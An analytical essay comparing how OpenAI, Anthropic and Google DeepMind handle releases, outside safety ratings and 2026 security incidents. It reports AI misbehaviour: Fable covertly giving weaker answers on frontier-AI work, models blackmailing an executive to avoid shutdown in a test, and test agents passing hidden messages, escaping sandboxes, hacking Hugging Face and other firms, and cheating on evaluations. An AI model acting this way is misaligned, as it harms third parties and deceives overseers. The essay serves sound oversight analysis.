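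No comparable dispute about catastrophic risk has become public at Google DeepMind. Its staff may have fewer complaints or better ways to settle them, or they may be keeping quiet because of what happened to Gebru and Mitchell.

### Reading dissent and silence

The number of public complaints is a poor measure of a lab's culture because it depends on how many concerns staff have, how many of them managers settle, and how safe staff feel taking the rest to the public. Suppose staff at each of two labs have 100 serious concerns in a year. Managers at the first lab settle 90, and staff feel safe enough to make 3 of the remaining 10 public. Managers at the second lab settle only 40, and staff are so afraid that they make only 3 of the remaining 60 public. Both labs produce three public complaints, although the first is a much better place to report a problem.

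Silence from staff is just as hard to interpret. Before May 2024, some of OpenAI's former staff had signed agreements that they weren't allowed to mention, so an observer might have mistaken their silence for loyalty.

Anonymous surveys could separate these explanations. A good one would ask staff whether they had held back a safety concern in the past year, whether managers had acted on the last one they raised, and whether they expected to be penalised for raising another. Repeating it every few months would show whether OpenAI's dismissals frightened staff, and for how long. The Future of Life Institute suggests a benchmark: at least 70 per cent of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

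No lab has published results that would let anyone apply this benchmark. AIWI has developed a survey with Coventry University but promises not to compare or rank companies. Staff therefore have no reason to flatter or punish their employer, but the survey can't show which lab is better. Companies may also resist outside surveys. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked its employees whether they would support internal whistleblowing channels.

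Even a well-run survey could mislead. Staff who fear being penalised may not answer, and someone on a team of five may doubt that any survey is anonymous. The labs would also need to include people who had recently left, because otherwise a company could improve its score by driving out its critics.

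## Does a lab's way of working show in the quality of its releases?

Some of OpenAI's own testers thought the GPT-4o update that flattered users felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A lab's way of working can explain a fault like this, because staff noticed something and managers had to decide how much weight to give it. Many other faults start with a coding error, a shortage of computing power or a dispute with a government, and are much weaker evidence about culture.

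Release quality is too vague to compare as a whole, but we can count parts of it: updates a lab withdrew, periods when its service got worse, safety documents it published late, launch policies it reversed, and wrong answers where a model's response should have been "I don't know". These counts need care because a lab that releases more models has more chances to get one wrong, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists sixteen Gemini cards dated 2026 alone.

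### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. Users sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. This change and several others had each looked helpful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main part of the score, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

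The update did well in automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version while the rest kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. The expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, were less happy. Some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported flattery. The release process had no test for flattery, even though OpenAI's rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Managers released the update on the strength of the good results, despite a few experts' unease.

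The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it, so a flattering model would do well both times. The testers' judgement was the only check that didn't depend on users' approval or on somebody having thought to write the right test in advance.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The repair was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a lot of people to the faulty model.

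OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a failed test can stop a release at the company. It does not show that a tester's hunch can, which was the harder part of the promise.

Google had a similar rollback in February 2024, when it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after the model drew, among other things, racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. As at OpenAI, a sensible change had an effect that nobody had tested for.

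### Anthropic's two bad patches

Anthropic has twice published detailed accounts of faults that made Claude worse without taking it offline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) covers the first set of faults, from August and early September 2025. The bugs were in the systems that run the model, not in the model itself. *Anthropic status* (2025), by the software developer Willison, reports that one bug affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for almost a month and another affected the larger Opus models for 56.5 hours. In the worst hour, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong kind of server. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

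Anthropic's tests missed these bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its average scores barely changed. The company also runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them. Privacy rules protected users by limiting how far engineers could read their conversations, but they also made the bad answers harder to find.

In spring 2026 users complained again, mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company reduced how long the model thinks by default, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It restored the old setting on April 7, after users said they would rather wait for better answers. On March 26 it released a change meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour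 away. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had chosen its actions. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep the model's messages short, found that scores on one evaluation fell by 3 per cent, and removed the instruction four days later.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of testing and the staff's own use of the product. An unrelated display change hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses the company of silently degrading the product for seven weeks. That is how long passed between the first change and the full explanation, but the first change wasn't silent, because Anthropic announced it inside the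 product. The company has since promised to have more staff use exactly the version customers have, run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable.

Anthropic changed its processes after the 2025 bugs, but users still noticed the 2026 faults before its tests detected them. Mowshowitz lists "non-excellent operations" among the things the company needs to fix, and these episodes support his criticism. They don't show much about how far Anthropic cares about quality, because five of the six causes were the kind of mistake that any company running complicated software makes. The sixth was the cut in thinking time, when Anthropic knowingly gave up some quality to make the product faster.

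### Late cards and changing scores

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and claimed that it beat competitors by "meaningful margins", but didn't publish a model card (Google's name for a system card) with it. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google said it had tested the model before release and that the report was on its way. Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, three weeks after the launch, and promised in it to release a detailed technical report once the series became generally available.

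That August, in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitment to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, which it had signed at an international summit in 2024. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the lab's reply that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

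Much of this dispute was about the word "release". Google called the March version a preview, but the public could already use it. If a preview doesn't count as a release, a lab can put off its safety documents for as long as it likes. That spring, OpenAI relied on the definition of a different term when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

Google has improved since then. In November 2025, the month it launched Gemini 3 Pro, it published both a model card and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). But Google DeepMind's list of model cards shows only the latest date for each card, so the Gemini 2.5 Pro entry is dated June 27, 2025, and a reader can't tell that the first version was late. A version of the list with entries up to November 5, 2026 has a card for Gemini 4 Argon but none for the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon,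 which selected users could already try. The lawmakers wanted the deadline to fall when a model becomes publicly accessible, so the missing Carbon card would not have broken even their rule.

Anthropic published a 319-page system card with Fable 5, its first generally available model of the Mythos class. OpenAI also published a system card for GPT-6 Astra, but changed some figures in its launch announcement of September 3, 2026 more than once. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the announcement. Astra's listed hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, started at 4.2 per cent, fell to 2 per cent that afternoon and later returned to 4.2. The listed score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics test fell from 87.8 per cent to 78, then rose to 83. OpenAI replied that small differences between test runs are normal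 and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate.

Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, and OpenAI reversed several that had favoured its own, so this looks more like disorganisation than an attempt to deceive. The thin documentation is a bigger problem. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. OpenAI also gave Fortune three explanations for briefly taking the announcement down: a software bug, an internet outage, and finally a reason it couldn't disclose.

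### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's 2026 launches of Mythos and Fable included some of the most careful release decisions at any lab and one of the hastiest. The company judged Mythos too dangerous for general use, so it showed the model to a few partners in April and then to several hundred organisations, mostly in infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to what Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

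Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on this. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help catch misuse, even when it had promised a business that it would keep none.

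These precautions annoyed users and probably cost sales. In an October reply to a critic, Dario Amodei named the delay to Mythos as one of the decisions that had been commercially costly. But Anthropic may have had another reason to limit the first release. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that the Mythos preview cost more than twice as much to use as Fable, and that even in June the company planned to take Fable out of its subscriptions after two weeks and keep it out until it had enough capacity. If Anthropic couldn't have served everyone in April, restricting Mythos cost it less than it seems.

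Anthropic took much less care over another safeguard. In one paragraph of the long system card, it disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with building frontier AI models, without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Researchers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the company "anti-science". Anthropic apologised the day after launch and agreed to make the limits visible by openly passing such requests to an older model.

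Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), was that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it and it has to be robust, whereas hidden limits allowed the company to "ship quickly". Hiding the limits was a bad choice even on safety grounds. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another tool, but one who unknowingly gets a poor answer may rely on it, perhaps in safety research. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a commentary in the business newsletter Stratechery, argues that the policy revealed a belief that only Anthropic should build frontier models. That goes further than the evidence, but the hidden limits do seem to have come from the company's convictions about risk, and a lab without those convictions would have had little reason to write the policy. Anthropic did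 at least disclose the limits itself.

Three days after launch, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without any trick. The company later trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted ordinary coding more often. Access returned on July 1, after nineteen days.

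If Anthropic's tests are right, the order is weak evidence of a bad release. The company had warned at launch that no safeguard was perfect, and government and private testers had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses. Anthropic's attitude may have contributed to the order. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* attributes the controls to Anthropic disputing how serious the flaw was, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A more accommodating company might have avoided the order with the same model. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which got on better with the administration, still faced a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic has since promised the government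 earlier access to its most capable models, so that officials can test the safeguards before release.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models difficult factual questions and measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Its autumn 2026 results are almost the reverse of what the labs' reputations suggest.

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
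|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. The rate is easy to misread. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent, although only a fifth of its responses were wrong.

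The firm also publishes a net score, which is roughly the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Carbon scores 54 and Opus 5.5 scores 48. Combined with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59 per cent of the questions right and 5 per cent wrong, while Opus 5.5 got about 65 per cent right and 17 per cent wrong. Opus answered more questions correctly but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers, so which model is better depends on whether the user can check the answers.

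Effort is how much reasoning a model is allowed to do before it answers. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at a high setting, so part of the gap may come from the settings.

Anthropic's reputation for care was once a good guide to these results. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November, Claude 4.1 Opus came first because it rarely guessed. A few months later, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Google had cut its rate by 38 percentage points between one model and the next. Google's culture can't have changed that much between two releases, so its engineers more likely changed how they trained the model to handle uncertainty.

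A lab's priorities could still influence that choice, since someone has to decide whether declining too often is worse than making things up. But a low guessing rate isn't always a sign of care. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking, the model with the lowest rate was MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined almost everything. OpenAI's own figure of 4.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra comes from a different test, and its system card omits the details needed to compare it with the 59 per cent for the later GPT-6.2.

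### Outages and testing time

We would learn more from comparing how often each lab's service fails, but the public records don't allow it. Companies usually report uptime, the share of the time that a service responds. Uptime figures would have missed the 2025 bugs because Claude was still responding. Anthropic listed those bugs on its public status page, in *Model output quality* (2025). But if we compared labs by counting such entries, the lab that admitted to the fewest problems would look the most reliable.

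Testing time would be even more useful, because pressure to release a model should affect it first. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess its newest models, after allowing six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, which is plausible for routine checks but less so for discovering unexpected abilities.

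Anthropic's figure of thousands of hours for Fable could represent a short period of testing, since fifty people working full-time would reach 4,000 hours in two weeks. Google hasn't published an equivalent figure, so its practice can't be compared. Each system card could easily give the dates when testers received the final model and when they reported, along with any changes the lab made in between.

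### Culture, scale or chance?

The best evidence of a lab's culture comes from cases where it was warned about a release and released anyway, or had a slower alternative and chose the faster option. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card was ready, and Anthropic hid Fable's limits because visible ones would have taken longer. Each decision saved time on a launch, so competition between the labs may explain these decisions better than differences in culture.

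The labs took different shortcuts. OpenAI trusted its users' approval, Google left the paperwork until later, and Anthropic relied on its own judgement of what other developers should be allowed to do. These choices fit the labs' reputations, but with only one case from each lab, the fit could be chance. A lab's way of working would be a more convincing explanation if the lab repeated its mistake after promising to stop. Google published its report on Gemini 3 Pro promptly, which counts against a lasting habit of delay.

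Scale and technical choices explain most of the rest. Running one model on three kinds of hardware creates faults that a smaller service wouldn't have, and a shortage of computing power limited access to Fable whatever Anthropic wanted. Chance also matters. If the Claude Code display hadn't happened to hide the deletion bug, staff with the same culture might have caught it before any customer did.

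## How do outside assessors rank the labs on safety?

The best-known outside safety ranking of AI labs puts Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Other assessors who grade published documents have recently put Anthropic first too, though they disagree about the other two labs. Tests of how the models behave don't produce a stable order. The rankings are a good guide to what a lab has published and promised, but a poor one to how its staff behave when a launch is close.

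### How the AI Safety Index works

For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. It also surveyed the companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese lab Z.ai responded. Seven outside experts, most of them professors, then gave each company a letter grade in every domain they knew well, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

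| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, Summer 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 |
| Overall, Winter 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.17 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |

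The three leaders' scores hardly moved between the two editions. A 0.03 drop in OpenAI's score lowered its overall grade from C+ to C in the institute's table, though the report's text still gives it a C+. xAI fell for more substantial reasons. Its chatbot Grok had reportedly produced sexual images of minors in large numbers, and for the first time the company did not return the survey.

Oddly, Anthropic's score stayed the same even though it weakened its pledge to pause training during those months. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the best grade in that domain. Although the reviewers were supposed to grade against absolute standards, they may have favoured the framework because it was still the most detailed one available, even with its most important promise weakened.

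The evidence stops in June, before the public launch of Fable 5, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, so the grades can't reflect how the labs handled any of these events.

### Documents and conduct

Of the 37 indicators, eight mainly reward disclosure, such as publishing a model's standing instructions, and ten reward written policies and pledges. The other 19 concern what companies and their models do, including how they test for dangerous capabilities and respond to incidents. This sorting is rough because some indicators, such as military use, cover both policy and practice.

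Conduct accounts for 19 of the 37 indicators, but much of the evidence for it also comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also warns that its focus on observable practices may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

If we convert the letter grades back to numbers, about three-quarters of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from governance, information sharing and safety frameworks, where most indicators concern documents and public statements. None of it comes from risk assessment, which covers the labs' testing. All three labs got a C+ there, but the institute put OpenAI slightly ahead for its broad range of tests and its varied outside testers. One reviewer complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

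A lab with better governance documents doesn't necessarily have better-behaved models. Meta got a D+ for governance and a D- for current harms, a domain that includes four sets of safety benchmarks. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai did worse than Meta on governance, with a D- and an F, but each got a C- for current harms. Anthropic's B for governance is therefore only weak evidence that its models are safer than OpenAI's.

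Even so, published policies have some value. Staff can cite them when a manager wants to ignore a limit, and critics could object to Anthropic's weaker pause pledge because the original was in writing.

### Are the gaps larger than the reviewers' disagreements?

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the reviewers disagreed. We can still estimate how much disagreement would make the ranking doubtful. Suppose reviewers' opinions of the gap between two labs have a standard deviation of 0.7 grade points, the difference between a B- and a C. If each of the seven reviewers has one general opinion of each lab, the average gap will have a standard error of 0.7/√7, or about 0.26 grade points.

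On that assumption, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (0.38) is about one and a half standard errors and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind (0.27) is about one, so a slightly different panel could easily have reversed either. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind (0.65) is about two and a half standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to the choice of reviewers. The gap between any of the three and xAI is far too large to be explained that way. If the reviewers judged each domain independently of the others, some of their errors would cancel out and all the gaps would be more reliable.

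Almost any weighting of the six domains gives the same order, because Anthropic's grade equals or beats OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's equals or beats Google DeepMind's. But this pattern may also arise because reviewers who already think well of a lab grade it generously in every domain. The panel barely changed between editions, so the repeated result shows that the reviewers are consistent but doesn't show that their grades are accurate.

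The institute's own politics probably affect the ranking less than critics might expect. It organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely, and one indicator gives companies credit for endorsing that statement. Another gives credit for answering the institute's survey, which all three main labs did. Both indicators are among the ten in the information sharing domain. If the ten are weighted equally, these two together could change a company's overall score by at most 0.14.

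The panel's opinions may matter more. One reviewer, David Krueger, founded an organisation concerned with AI risk and called the companies' lack of credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. Another, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Such reviewers may mark every company down, which wouldn't change the ranking. But the index also gives credit to companies whose leaders talk publicly about catastrophic risks, which helps Anthropic, whose chief executive often does.

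Every lab does badly on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy", and graded them above the rest only for their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". To someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger, the D grades on existential safety should matter much more than which lab came first.

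### Where the order changes

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their models. In its first edition, in October 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 36, behind OpenAI's GPT-4 on 48 and Google's PaLM 2 on 40. By December 2025, Anthropic ranked highest of the three companies and OpenAI lowest. IBM, which doesn't build frontier models, came first overall with 95. The index measures openness, so a high score isn't evidence that a company has good control over dangerous capabilities.

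SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. In 2025 it put Anthropic only two percentage points ahead of OpenAI, and Google DeepMind slightly behind Meta. The AI Safety Index is not fully independent of these ratings, because its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks. The institute's own reviewers do the grading, however, and they put Google DeepMind above Meta.

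Researchers can also test the models instead of relying on the documents. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which 16 models from several companies controlled a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Most of the leading models usually tried to blackmail him.

| Assessment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
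|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Stanford transparency index, December 2025 (out of 100) | 46 | 35 | 41 |
| SaferAI's framework ratings, 2025 | 35% | 33% | 20% |
| Blackmail rate, June 2025 (lower is better) | 96% (Claude Opus 4) | 80% (GPT-4.1) | 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The blackmail scenario was contrived and left the models few other options, so these rates don't predict what the models would do in an office. Anthropic published a result that made its own model look as bad as any rival's, which is some evidence of candour.

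That summer Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models, after relaxing some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic's researchers found that o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, behaved at least as well as Claude in most of their tests for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse more readily than Claude did. OpenAI's researchers found that Claude declined to answer up to 70 per cent of certain factual questions when it was unsure, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Claude was worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to trick it into breaking its rules.

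The differences between OpenAI's own models were as striking as those between companies. OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4o within a year of each other, under the same leaders and with much the same culture. Training methods are therefore more likely than culture to explain most of what these tests measured, as with Artificial Analysis' guessing rates.

All of these tests used models that the companies had released or were about to replace. In 2026 METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary, explains that the evaluators could read the models' written reasoning and confidential evidence about how each company controls its AI agents. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR made public, but had no editorial control.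 Because all four companies took part in the same exercise, it allows a better comparison than separate visits on different terms.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR, which had been checking Anthropic's safety arguments since 2025, reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report with access to some inside information. Anthropic had argued in the report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, partly because of later evidence, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

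From August 12 to October 29, METR looked more closely at whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the project and interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees. According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data they saw included training metrics, the computing power used for each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic didn't offer.

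METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

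The work also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. The public version of the August 2026 risk report described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

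The public wording was accurate, but it left readers more reassured than Anthropic's own staff were. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety framework includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed that threshold. Reviewers who compile a public scorecard can credit Anthropic for publishing a risk report, but they can't see that the private version is worded less confidently.

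Inside access also helps evaluators judge what staff believe. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them work 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its own estimate of twice the progress shows how misleading a company survey can be when nobody checks it against other data. METR also learned when most employees first got to use each model, including models Anthropic never released, which outsiders couldn't learn from public launches alone.

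### What METR could not show

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of how fast its algorithms were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who is now its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were also commercially sensitive. We can't tell from the redactions which motive was stronger, because a lab worried about a race would hide the same facts as a lab protecting its profits.

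The terms of access varied between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a lighter review of another part of the August report, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the study of acceleration, METR had the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to redact, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

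METR isn't wholly independent either. It took no payment from Anthropic for the study, but it used the company's models for free. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could lose it future access, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to soften its criticism.

Anthropic deserves credit for allowing METR's investigation, which led to a report that embarrassed the company. A lab that refused such an investigation would have avoided the criticism. METR has not published an equivalent study of research acceleration at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so its findings do not show that either company describes its own progress more frankly than Anthropic does.

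Anthropic also limited what METR could learn about its priorities. The original plan included checking how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders have reason to want this figure because OpenAI did not keep its promise of computing power to its Superalignment team. The figure would be a better measure of how much weight Anthropic gives to safety than most of the index's 37 indicators.

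## Why did different labs have the same security incidents in 2026?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into other organisations' computer systems while the companies were testing the models. This happened at all four companies even though they have different owners, staff and habits, and outside assessors had given them quite different safety grades.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their own cases at length, so their cases are the easiest to compare. Both companies have an interest in making their failures sound understandable, though each has also published facts that embarrassed it.

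### How the models got out

Before releasing a new model, labs test whether it can break into computers, so that they know what safeguards it needs. Typically, the model has to attack a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The lab switches off the safeguards that would normally block such work, to measure the most the model can do. It relies on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the model away from real targets.

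OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the company's incident back to May, when agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) began leaving one another messages in an internal software library. Some also used the library to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the library. Security staff closed some gaps and rebuilt it, but the leaders of that response didn't know about the messages or understand how much they mattered, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again. On July 11 they began breaking into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to their test.

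Much of this effort was futile. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they believed the scoring also checked how they had found it, which OpenAI's version didn't.

Hugging Face caught the intruders itself and announced the attack on July 16. There are two accounts of how OpenAI found out, and in both, Hugging Face noticed first. OpenAI says one of its own security alerts went off on July 19, and that it connected the two events the next day and then told Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's November complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company learned of the problem only after hearing from Hugging Face.

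Two days after OpenAI admitted its part, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that within a day Anthropic had found three break-ins. All three happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

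In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database of customer records. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed in about an hour. In the third, an unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it identified the company as real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

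| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | The sandbox, and the passing on of early warnings | A contractor's sandbox that was open to the internet |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic; the two victims it first reached had not noticed |
| Time to detect | Eight days from the start of the break-in, nearly eight weeks from the first signs | About three months for the earliest of the first three cases, about seven for the fourth |
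| From detection to disclosure | Two days | Six days for the first three cases |
| First explanation | Models "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal | Mainly an operational failure |
| Later explanation | Misaligned models, missing monitors and poor escalation | Misaligned models as well as an operational failure |
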